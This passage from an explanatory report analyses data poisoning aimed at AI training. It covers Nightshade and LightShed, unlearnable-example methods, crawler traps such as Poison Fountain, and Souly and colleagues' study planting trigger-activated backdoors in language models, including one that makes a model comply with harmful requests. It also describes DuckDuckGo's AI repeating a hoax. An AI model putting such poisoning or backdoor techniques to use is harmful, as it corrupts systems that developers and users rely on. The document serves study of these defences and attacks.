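The Chicago group later attacked the captioning step. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) altered pictures so that the trainer's own captioning model would give them false captions. The method fooled commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft more than 73% of the time, without access to their internals. Wu and colleagues accept that defences can be effective, but found that an attacker who knows the defence can get around it. They expect attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, lowering the quality of training data and making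 image models more expensive to develop.

### LightShed

The Nightshade tests used general filters. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built one specifically for protected pictures. Anyone can download the protection tools, so to build such a filter, a trainer can run Nightshade on many ordinary pictures, compare each picture before and after, and teach a model what the difference looks like.

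That model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs something from the compressed version. LightShed's autoencoder learns to ignore the subject of a picture and reconstruct only the perturbation, $\hat\delta$. The program then calculates the entropy of the result, a measure of how varied its values are. A clean picture should give a nearly blank map with very little entropy. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program flags the picture as protected and subtracts the perturbation, as Martin and colleagues describe:

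$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$$

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. They also report that it removes the poison effectively and works against Glaze and several other tools, and that one trained model can recognise more than one kind of protection.

If a developer could match that detection rate in practice, artists could no longer rely on concept sparsity to keep the number of poisoned pictures they need small. Only one of the 4,800 poisoned pictures in the earlier example would get through. To get 4,800 past the filter, artists would have to post 24 million poisoned pictures of the same concept, a hundred times the number of clean ones. The developer could also tolerate a few false alarms, since wrongly discarding one clean picture in 10,000 would remove only 60,000 from a dataset of 600 million.

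Foerster and colleagues measured the detection rate on poison they made with a tool they had. Poison from a new version of Nightshade, or from a tool whose makers keep it private, might look different enough to escape until somebody retrains the detector. Removal is also harder than detection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), who stripped protections by asking ordinary image-to-image models to remove the noise, reported that LightShed failed to remove Mist, a tool that works somewhat like Glaze. One of them had also worked on LightShed. Fifteen participants compared pictures of cats from different models, and more than 85% of the time they preferred those from models trained on never-protected images to those from models trained on images LightShed had cleaned.

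That is weaker evidence for Mist than it sounds, because participants showed no significant preference between never-protected images and Mist-protected ones that nobody had cleaned. LightShed may have failed by damaging the pictures while cleaning them, rather than by leaving the protection in place. OpenAI's GPT-4o did much better, with participants preferring the results from pictures it had cleaned even to those from never-protected images. The study didn't include Nightshade.

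Making protection that survives such cleaning seems difficult. The same researchers modified UnGANable, which protects faces from deepfakes, to account for their cleaning method when computing each perturbation. In a test on 17 pictures, the cleaning still defeated the protection on 83% of them.

Foerster and colleagues say they published LightShed to warn artists and encourage the development of better tools. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, a team member, called it "a chance to co-evolve defenses" in the University of Cambridge's announcement. The team releases its code only on request for research, which slows down a hobbyist but probably not a company with its own engineers. The group's later notice, TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), says more bluntly that the existing tools offer "only a false sense of protection".

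The Chicago group had already conceded part of this when it released Nightshade, saying the tool was unlikely to stay effective because AI companies would find ways around it. The group defends Nightshade as a deterrent, which doesn't require every poisoned picture to work. Zhao has compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch because someone keeps stealing it, according to The Week's *Nightshade*.

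As with Glaze, an illustrator who only wants to stay out of the dataset also benefits if the developer detects the poison and discards her picture. A developer building a large dataset has little reason to restore the picture instead.

### Downloads and damage

People downloaded Nightshade more than 250,000 times in its first five days. By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze together had almost nine million downloads, according to the University of Cambridge. LightShed's project page gives the figure as 8.8 million and cites a Forbes article from April 2025.

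These numbers show that many people object to how developers collect pictures, or are at least curious about resisting it. They don't show how much poison is online. One person may download several versions, and some people never run the program or post the result. The combined figure also doesn't separate the two tools. If each of the first 250,000 downloads had led to one poisoned picture online, spread evenly over LAION-Aesthetic's concepts, each concept would have received about 11. Artists favour certain subjects, such as dragons, so those would have received more, but popular subjects also have more clean pictures to outweigh.

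There is no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a deployed model. All the successes that Shan and colleagues report come from models they trained or updated themselves. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no deployed model has been damaged, because a developer whose model was poisoned would have little reason to announce it and could go back to an earlier version before the public noticed. Outsiders would also struggle to tell poisoning from the ordinary faults of an image generator. But image generators have not visibly become worse at the subjects artists like to draw, which they should have if poisoning on the scale of the experiments were common. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by running a detector like LightShed on a recent open dataset and counting the poisoned images.

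### Can poison make licences the cheaper choice?

The Chicago group says it wants Nightshade to make licensing a viable alternative, not to break models. The tool puts "a small incremental price on each piece of data" that a developer takes without authorization, as quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art into ‘Poison’ for Generative AI Image Engines*. The group argues that opt-out lists can't do this because developers can ignore them without consequences and outsiders can't verify who complied.

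For a dataset of $N$ pictures, a developer that cares only about cost would buy licences if

$$N\ell < N(s+f)+qD$$

where $\ell$ is the price of a licence per picture, $s$ is the cost of scraping one, $f$ is the cost of filtering it, $q$ is the chance that poison gets through and ruins the model, and $D$ is the cost of repairing the damage. Nightshade can raise $f$ and $q$.

The increase in $f$ is probably tiny. MONET used a total of about six seconds of processor time for each picture in the final dataset, which costs a third of a cent at a rental price of two dollars an hour. A detector that looks at each picture once should add less than that. A licence at one dollar per picture would cost 300 times as much as all of MONET's processing. Cleaning pictures with the best commercial models costs more, and Pleimling and colleagues could afford to run GPT-4o on only some of their test images.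 But a developer would need to clean only the pictures the detector flags, and could drop them instead.

That leaves $qD$. Training a large model is expensive, so even a small chance of having to retrain could matter more than the cost of filtering. This is the better version of Zhao's argument, and it depends on developers being unsure whether their filters work. Wu and colleagues' attack on captioning models adds to that uncertainty, while LightShed reduces it. Developers can also limit $D$ by testing a model on many concepts during training and returning to an earlier copy when it starts getting one wrong.

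The inequality leaves out a third choice, using other free pictures. Developers already hold billions of images collected before Nightshade existed. If poison makes one illustrator's new work risky to train on, a developer loses almost nothing by skipping it. The illustrator can charge for a licence only if her pictures offer something the free ones don't.

Shan and colleagues suggest that Disney could poison its images of Cinderella. A studio that publishes a large share of all the pictures of a new character could reach the 2% by itself, and a developer that wants its model to draw the character has few clean substitutes. News photographers are in a similar position with recent events. An illustrator who draws dragons has to rely on thousands of strangers to poison their dragon pictures too. The studio needs the least help, and it already has lawyers and a licensing department.

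## Unlearnable examples: data from which a model learns nothing useful

Glaze and Nightshade both try to teach an image generator something false. Unlearnable examples are instead altered so that a model does very well on them during training and then fails on ordinary data. Researchers developed them mainly for classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "bird" or "ship", or recognise whose face a photograph shows. The owner of a labelled picture collection would add faint noise to all the pictures before publishing them. People could still use the pictures, but a classifier trained on them would do little better than guessing.

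### Removing the reason to learn

Training measures a model's error on each example, called the loss, and changes the parameters to reduce it. If the loss is already close to zero, the parameters hardly change. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, turned this against the trainer. They looked for noise that makes each picture so easy to classify that the model has no need to learn what the picture shows:

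$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its label and $\delta$ the noise. The classifier $f_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset. The cap $\epsilon$ limits the change to each colour value, usually to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The inner minimisation is the owner's search for noise, and the outer one is ordinary training. Both lower the same loss, so this is a "min-min" problem.

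Adversarial training, a standard way to make classifiers harder to fool, has a maximum on the inside instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In this version the noise makes each picture as hard as possible, and the model has to learn features that survive it.

To solve the min-min problem, the owner needs a stand-in for the trainer's model. She trains it for a few steps on the noisy pictures, then nudges every pixel in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping the noise within the cap. She repeats this until the stand-in classifies nearly every training picture correctly. She can compute separate noise for each picture or one pattern for each class.

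### A worked example

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs using two measurements. Ear shape $e$ is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. Texture $t$, a faint pattern in the pixels, is +0.5 or −0.5 equally often for both animals, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The classifier computes a score $s=w_e e+w_t t$ and labels the animal "cat" if $s$ is positive. The weights $w_e$ and $w_t$ both start at zero.

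Before publishing, the owner adds 10 to the texture value of every cat image and subtracts 10 from that of every dog image. The change can be invisible because she alters each of thousands of pixels only very slightly. Her alterations add up because they follow a coordinated pattern, while natural grain is random and mostly cancels out.

The trainer uses a common loss, $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$, where $y$ is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The first training step moves each weight in proportion to the average of its measurement times the label, which is 1 for ears and 10 for texture. With a step size of 0.2, the new weights are:

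$$w_e=0.2\times\tfrac12\times 1=0.1\qquad\qquad w_t=0.2\times\tfrac12\times 10=1$$

A protected cat now scores at least 9.6, and the classifier is more than 99.99% sure of it. Almost no loss remains, so the next step adds only about 0.00001 to the ear weight. The classifier then meets clean pictures:

| Clean picture | Ear shape | Texture | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +1 | +0.5 | +0.6 | Cat (right) |
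| Cat | +1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | Dog (wrong) |
| Dog | −1 | +0.5 | +0.4 | Cat (wrong) |
| Dog | −1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | Dog (right) |

The model does no better than chance. Longer training wouldn't help, because every further step moves the texture weight nearly ten times as far as the ear weight. If the model had trained on unprotected pictures, the first step would have left the texture weight at zero, and the model would have got all four answers right. Researchers call a signal like the added texture a shortcut.

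### The 2021 results

Huang and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, where guessing is right 10% of the time. ResNet-18, a small standard classifier, reached about 95% accuracy on clean test pictures after training on unprotected data. It reached 19.93% when every training picture carried its own protective noise, and 16.42% when all pictures in a class shared one pattern. Random noise of the same strength had no effect when it differed from picture to picture. One random pattern per class did lower accuracy, but stopping training after about 15 passes through the data avoided most of the damage.

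Someone who owns only one category of a dataset can also protect it. When the team added noise only to the bird images, the classifier misclassified almost all clean bird images, while its accuracy on the other nine classes barely fell. The team also protected 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset, using noise computed from photographs of 100 other people. The trained model recognised the protected people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

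However, the same model could still determine fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from photographs of the other 10,525 people. A face-search service mainly needs this ability to match a new photograph against stored ones, so the protection would probably do little against it.

### How trainers recover the content

Adversarial training brought accuracy back up to 79% in Huang and colleagues' own tests. In the cat-and-dog example, the trainer would shift each picture's texture by up to 10 against its label. Texture would then no longer predict the label, but ear shape still would, because faint noise can't change it. However, adversarial training takes far more computing than ordinary training and can lower accuracy on clean data.

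Compression takes much less computation. A countermeasure called Image Shortcut Squeezing converts the pictures to greyscale or compresses them as JPEGs before training. Greyscale conversion removes any signal that lies in the differences between colours, and JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, including much of the noise. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, measured the effect of JPEG compression on several kinds of protection, using a classifier already trained on other pictures. Against a method called GUE, light compression (quality 90 out of 100) raised accuracy from 23% to 61%. Against Huang and colleagues' noise, very heavy compression (quality 10) closed the gap, with accuracy of 74.5% for protected pictures and 74.0% for unprotected ones compressed the same way.

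Trainers can also dilute protected data with clean data, often without meaning to. Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with separate noise for each protected picture:

| Share of pictures protected | Accuracy, trained on all pictures | Accuracy, trained on the clean ones only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – |

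The collapse happens only when little or no clean data is left. Huang and colleagues reply that the protected pictures still contribute almost nothing, which is what their owner wanted. They are partly right, because with 80% of the pictures protected, those pictures added 2.6 points instead of the roughly 10.7 they would have added if clean, so the noise withheld about three-quarters of their value. But a trainer who throws away a fifth of the pictures loses only 1.2 points, so the owner of that fifth can't hurt the trainer much, even with perfect noise.

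Pretraining is an even bigger problem, because most people who build a classifier today start from a pretrained one. Li and colleagues found that with Huang's noise, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached only 16.4% accuracy, but a pretrained one reached 61.8%, compared with 84.1% on unprotected pictures. With another method, TUE, pretraining raised accuracy from 10.7% to 82.7%, so the method protected almost nothing. To check that pretraining was the cause, the team replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and accuracy fell steadily.

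In the worked example, if the classifier starts with an ear weight of 5, it already gets every protected picture right with a loss below 0.01, so the first step raises the texture weight to only about 0.013. The texture weight would have to pass 10 before texture could outweigh ears on a clean picture.

Some trainers also weaken the noise by freezing a pretrained model's early layers and training only the rest. According to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), those early layers respond mainly to the broad shapes and shading that dominate natural photographs. Most protective noise is finer than that, so little of it reaches the layers that are still learning. In the paper's tests on Huang's noise, a classifier trained from scratch reached 18.5% accuracy, while a pretrained one with frozen early layers reached 65.2%.

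### Noise for pretrained models

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called BAIT, which gives each class $i$ its own noise $\delta^i$ and tests that noise on pictures of other classes:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big),\qquad i\neq j$$

The condition on the right simulates the trainer, who fits a pretrained model to cat pictures that carry cat noise and the label "cat". The expression on the left represents the owner's goal, which is to adjust the dog noise until the model classifies a cat picture carrying it as "dog". Noise that can do this overrides what the model has already learned about cats. The search starts with the classes the model confuses most easily and ends with the least similar ones.

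BAIT is built to stop a trainer who retrains every layer of a pretrained classifier on a dataset in which the owner has protected every picture. It held the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.4% accuracy, and to 20.4% after moderate compression at JPEG quality 30, but accuracy rose to 68.1% at quality 10. Li and colleagues discount that last result because the pictures then look badly damaged. But a trainer cares more about accuracy than looks, and unprotected pictures compressed that far gave only 74.0%.

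Wang and colleagues assume a trainer who freezes the early layers. They first tried computing the noise from the trainer's own pretrained weights. This kept accuracy to 28% when the weights matched exactly, but it rose to 45% or more when the trainer used different ones, and an owner rarely knows which weights a stranger will use. Their second approach makes the noise resemble natural image features. Early layers consist of channels, each of which detects something like an edge or a texture. The method penalises noise that changes which channels respond together:

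$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\lVert G_\theta(x+\delta)-G_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

$G$ measures how strongly each pair of channels responds together, $G_{\text{ref}}$ is the same measure for the original picture in a fixed reference model, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With frozen layers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 33.0%, about half the figure for Huang's noise. A determined trainer could raise accuracy by pretraining classifiers specifically to filter out unnatural detail. When the team did this, accuracy rose to 47.2%, or 55.3% with the strongest filtering.

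### Making the labels ambiguous

Instead of planting an easy signal, an owner can make the pictures hard to tell apart. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, do this by raising the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier:

$$\beta=1-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_c\,p(c\mid x)\Big]$$

Here $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that picture $x$ belongs to class $c$. If pictures that look a certain way are cats 70% of the time and dogs 30%, the best answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. To estimate this error rate for a real dataset, the method counts the labels of each picture's neighbours in feature space, giving closer neighbours more weight. It then alters the pictures, within the usual cap of 8 steps, so that the labels of neighbouring pictures differ more. On CIFAR-10 the estimated error rate rose from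 5.7% to 24.5%.

A proof shows that the method will not lower the estimated Bayes error if its steps are sufficiently small and the measure of similarity changes smoothly. For photographs, the owner also has to know the feature extractor that measures similarity.

This guarantee is weaker than "provably unlearnable" suggests. It sets no minimum increase in Bayes error, and it applies to the protected pictures, while the trainer wants to classify clean ones. If someone randomly flipped 40% of the labels in a set of cat and dog pictures, the Bayes error would be 40%, yet the best rule would stay the same and would classify clean pictures perfectly. Huang's class patterns have the opposite effect, making the protected pictures trivially easy to classify but ruining accuracy on clean ones. Wang and colleagues describe a different method that certifies an upper limit on test accuracy, which is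 closer to what an owner needs.

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. The trainer is assumed to be able to use any learning method and add other clean data, but to have no clean copies of the protected pictures. With half of CIFAR-10 protected, accuracy fell to 69.7%, compared with 92.5% when that half carried Huang's noise. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.2%, so including the protected half made the model less accurate, and a trainer who could identify that half should discard it. When the owner protected everything, accuracy was 28.1%, and adversarial training raised it to 74.5%.

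### Protecting text and captioned images

Text has no pixels to adjust slightly, and a chatbot's answers don't fall into a fixed set of classes. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one language model to reword text so that another model fine-tuned on it performs poorly. The owner starts with a set of questions and answers and changes only the questions. For each batch, the rewording model writes four versions. The program briefly fine-tunes a stand-in model on each version and measures its loss on clean questions. It rewards versions that raise this loss and penalises those that stray too far from the original meaning or read unnaturally. In one case the rewording model added "After locating the other endpoint" to a maths problem. The addition reads well but gives away a step of the solution, which a teacher might not want.

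The assumed trainer is strong. He can choose any model and fine-tuning method, knows that the text may be protected, and can paraphrase it or mix in other text, but he lacks the clean originals. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open language model:

| Test | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on clean text | Fine-tuned on protected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
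| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| RACE (reading) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |

On the first two tests, fine-tuning on the protected text made the model much worse than it had been before. On the last three, the trainer still gained something, and on MATH kept more than three-quarters of the benefit.

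Mixing in clean data did not help the trainer as it had with pictures. When only 20% of the fine-tuning text was protected and the rest was clean text from a similar source, accuracy on ARC-Challenge still fell from 91.2% to 40.8%. One likely reason is that the model could already answer most of the questions, so the protected text disrupted an existing ability instead of preventing the model from learning a new one. Some of the scores probably also depend on whether a model answers in the expected form. Before fine-tuning, the capable open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 21.6% on ARC-Challenge, which is worse than guessing among four options.

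Protection was weaker when the trainer updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, and adversarial training was the most effective deliberate countermeasure. Zhao and colleagues used at most 1,200 questions per dataset, so nobody knows whether a fifth would be enough in a much larger collection. The rewording model took about 1.5 to 20 hours to train on one data-centre graphics card, and then reworded each question in less than two seconds.

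Material that pairs pictures with text is harder to protect, because a model can learn from whichever part is unaltered. In one test, altering only the pictures raised the trained model's accuracy by almost five points. In *To See is Not to Learn*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose MMGuard, which adds noise to the picture and a few trigger words to the question. It also steers the model's attention so that the answer comes to depend on the noise and the trigger words together. Ordinary pictures and questions contain neither, so what the model has learned doesn't apply to them.

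The assumed trainer fine-tunes a pretrained model that answers questions about images, and may know about the protection. When the data owner knew nothing about the trainer's model, MMGuard lowered that model's accuracy by roughly 1.5 to 8 points. Cleaning both the images and the text reduced the loss to less than 4 points. The trigger words are also easy to notice. Human and AI raters gave the protected text about 2 out of 3 for naturalness, compared with 2.86 for the originals.

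### Which owners it suits

Unlearnable examples make the most sense for an owner who publishes a whole collection that trainers can't get elsewhere. A hospital might release labelled scans for teaching, or an exam board its past questions. The owner controls every public copy, knows the labels, has the resources for a day of computing, and can expect trainers to fine-tune on the collection. The owner could also keep the clean originals and license them to developers who pay. BAIT and TextCloak were both built for roughly this case. As with Glaze, the owner still has to commit to the noise before the trainer picks a countermeasure. The protection also ends once someone leaks the full set of originals.

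An illustrator with 50 pictures in a web-scale crawl has almost none of these advantages. Millions of clean pictures dilute hers. Developers resize and recompress the pictures they collect. Some also replace the captions, which may remove the label she tied the noise to. Most of the experiments on pictures concern classifiers, not the image generators she is worried about, and the MMGuard experiments do not include pretraining from scratch.

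She might do better if she supplied nearly all the examples of some category, as in the tests with birds and with 50 faces. Her own name could be such a category, but a pretrained generator can already draw, just as the face model could already compare faces. For everything else, even perfect noise would only stop the model from learning from her 50 pictures. The developer would not notice the difference, and she could get the same result by asking the crawler not to collect them, if it complied.

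## Poisoned text and traps for crawlers

Writers can't protect an article the way Glaze protects a picture. Readers see every word, so a change that misleads a model will probably mislead readers too. TextCloak can reword exam questions, but few novelists or reporters would let software rewrite their sentences. Opponents of language-model training have mostly tried instead to feed crawlers material that readers never see or don't believe.

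### Endless pages

A crawler discovers pages by following links. A tarpit traps it by generating pages on request that link only to more generated pages. Nepenthes, a free program that a pseudonymous programmer released in January 2025, sends these pages slowly to keep the crawler waiting. Site owners can also have it fill the pages with babble, meaningless text that imitates the word order of real sentences, in the hope that somebody trains a model on it.

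Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, introduced AI Labyrinth two months later. It adds links that people can't see, which lead to pages that an AI model wrote in advance. The pages are unrelated to the site, but their content is true because Cloudflare didn't want to spread misinformation. A visitor that follows several of these links in a row is almost certainly a program, even if it presents itself as a browser, so the links also help Cloudflare identify and block crawlers.

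Traps will probably remain useful for recognizing crawlers longer than for slowing them down. One slow site barely delays a crawler that has thousands of other connections open, and the crawler's operator can limit how many pages it takes from any one site.

### Faulty code, false news and decoy text

In Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, website owners hide links in their pages, and crawlers that follow them collect a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies, and argued that regulation can't stop a technology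 that is already available worldwide. Nobody outside the project knows how many sites have joined.

The Reddit group PoisonAI, also founded in January 2026, is closer to a running joke. It had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members post invented news and reply to one another as if it were true. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* quotes the headline "FDA rules vanilla soy lattes are legally three bean soup". Reddit told AdNews that it takes no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire.

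*Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* (Foley, July 2026) describes ShieldFont, a free typeface in six weights. The font relies on the difference between the text stored in a web page and the shapes a browser draws. Fonts can replace one set of shapes with another, a feature designers normally use to join, for example, an "f" to an "i". ShieldFont uses this feature to show readers the real words where the stored text contains decoys, so a scraper that copies the page's text gets the decoys instead.

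Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel that tests computer hardware, hides false data in its charts. According to *Czas zatruć AI*, a short post on the Polish link-sharing site Wykop, chatbots then give cookie recipes instead of frame rates. If so, the chatbots probably get the false data when they look up the charts, since a recipe hidden in a few charts would be unlikely to change what a model learns in pretraining.

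### What 250 documents can do

Poison Fountain was reportedly inspired by a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and several research institutes. The Backdash's *There reportedly is now a “Poison Fountain”* says the study suggests that a few malicious documents can "completely damage a model's performance", but the study tested something much narrower.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents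 into the training data and trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes. They made some variations in the amount of clean data and trained each combination from three random starts.

To detect gibberish, they measured the perplexity of what each model wrote:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here $w_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ tokens, and $p$ is the probability of that token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones. The team counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the poison made up a shrinking share of the data:

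| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack failed with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously tended to assume that an attacker needed a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison.

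The likely explanation resembles Nightshade's concept sparsity. Imagine a model that learns perfectly how often each continuation follows a given piece of text. If $n_p$ poisoned documents and $n_c$ clean ones contain that text, the probability of the poisoned continuation is:

$$P\approx\frac{n_p}{n_p+n_c}$$

No clean document contains an invented trigger, so $n_c$ is zero and $P$ is 1 however large the dataset grows. If instead 250 pages claim that a president has died and a million others report what he did the following week, the false continuation has a probability of about 0.025%. The formula implies that even one poisoned document is enough when the trigger is invented, but in practice a model needs many examples to learn the pattern.

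Souly and colleagues designed their 250-document attack to leave the model unharmed when the trigger is absent, because a backdoor is only useful to an attacker if nobody notices it. That might suit a spy or a criminal, but it does little for a protester who wants chatbots to get worse, since ordinary users never type the trigger. A writer with a very unusual name might have more use for the attack, with her name as the trigger, because it is almost as rare in clean text as an invented one, but the experiments didn't test names.

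The result also holds for attacks that make a model produce something other than gibberish. In a second set of experiments, the team taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In a third, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a freely available Meta model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed.

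Even such a backdoor might not survive in a commercial chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. They also put the poison straight into the training data without filtering it, and long runs of random tokens are among the easier things for a quality filter to catch. Their largest dataset was small by current standards. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on about 21 times as much text.

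The study didn't measure how much poison would make a model worse in general. Earlier pretraining experiments with other aims gave the attacker control of 0.1% of the data. If broad damage needed that much, poisoners would have to supply nearly 10 million of the 9.8 billion web documents that remained after Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates, and many more to make up for those that later filters would remove.

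### The rabies answer

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI feature, Search Assist, presented as news a false story that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, and gave 7 June as the date of Trump's death. The story had been one of the group PoisonAI's favourites for some time. In the group's version, Vance bit Trump after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said it would give him superpowers.

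The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited two pages. One was an ABC News report about the unrelated death of a man in Ohio. The other was an article by WKNA49, which Tom's Guide took for an official news channel. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI and had based its story on the group's posts. The hoax therefore seems to have reached DuckDuckGo through a second site, which made it look as though someone had confirmed it.

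The evidence strongly suggests that DuckDuckGo's false answer about Trump's death came from retrieval rather than training. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web for relevant content, writes a short answer from it and links to one or two sources. DuckDuckGo also runs its AI features on other companies' models, including small ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral (Dellinger, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, 2026). Several accounts nevertheless blamed training. An AI-written entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), partly attributes the answer to poisoned training data.

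The dates also fit, because news outlets reported the answer on 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death, and pretraining takes much longer than that. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and it fixed the result without waiting for a new model.

A published screenshot shows the question "when did trump die of rabies". Someone who types that already assumes that Trump is dead, and the matching pages are almost all hoaxes or reports of other rabies deaths. AdNews writes that the false answer also appeared when users asked whether the president was dead, which would be a worse failure. Either way, the case shows that a search tool can repeat an invented story if it relies on whatever pages match the question, but not that PoisonAI's posts have changed any model's parameters.

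Other stunts get the same misleading label. The security expert Schneier gave the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* to an account of Germain's hot-dog page. The news aggregator PulseAugur lists a Register report that a $12 web address and a single Wikipedia edit led several chatbots to state that the card game 6 Nimmt! had a champion. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that Cornell University researchers found that user-written content, such as Reddit posts, can be used to manipulate AI agents that search the web and cite sources.

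Search tools do better when reliable sources have covered the subject. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that the chatbots handled it surprisingly well. Propaganda usually concerns wars and elections, which thousands of journalists cover. Hardly anyone but the pranksters had written about hot-dog-eating reporters or a 6 Nimmt! champion, so a search turned up nothing to contradict the pranksters.

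### Which poison gets through

A page that misleads a search tool today may never reach a model's training data. Olmo 3's filters would probably remove most tarpit babble, because it is poor text by almost any measure. They would reduce reposts of the same rabies article to one copy, but would keep posts that retell the story in different words. A developer can exclude PoisonAI by dropping everything from that group, since its name makes its purpose obvious, but copies on sites like WKNA49 might remain.

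Filters like these measure how well a page is written, so a well-written false claim can pass. The poison most likely to get through is therefore plausible, varied and posted on many sites. Poison Fountain's code comes closer to this than PoisonAI's jokes, because code with a subtle bug looks much like working code. But a developer can collect thousands of samples from the public stream and train a detector on them, as LightShed did with Nightshade. The developer can also run some of the code and discard what fails.

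Developers can also rely less on the open web by licensing archives, reusing crawls from before 2025 or having models write new training text. Machine rewriting would remove strange triggers and babble, but it might preserve plausible falsehoods. An anonymous commenter in *Poison Fountain*, a forum thread about the project, argued that much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which poisoned web pages don't affect. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a program rewards good results. If code has to pass tests to earn a reward, the model may unlearn bad habits from pretraining. This works less well for subjects where a program can't check the results.

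Commercial developers say little in public about how they look for deliberate poison. Souly and colleagues, some of whom work for Anthropic, recommend filtering data before training and searching the finished model for backdoors. They point out that a poisoner, like an artist using Glaze, has to act before the defender does.

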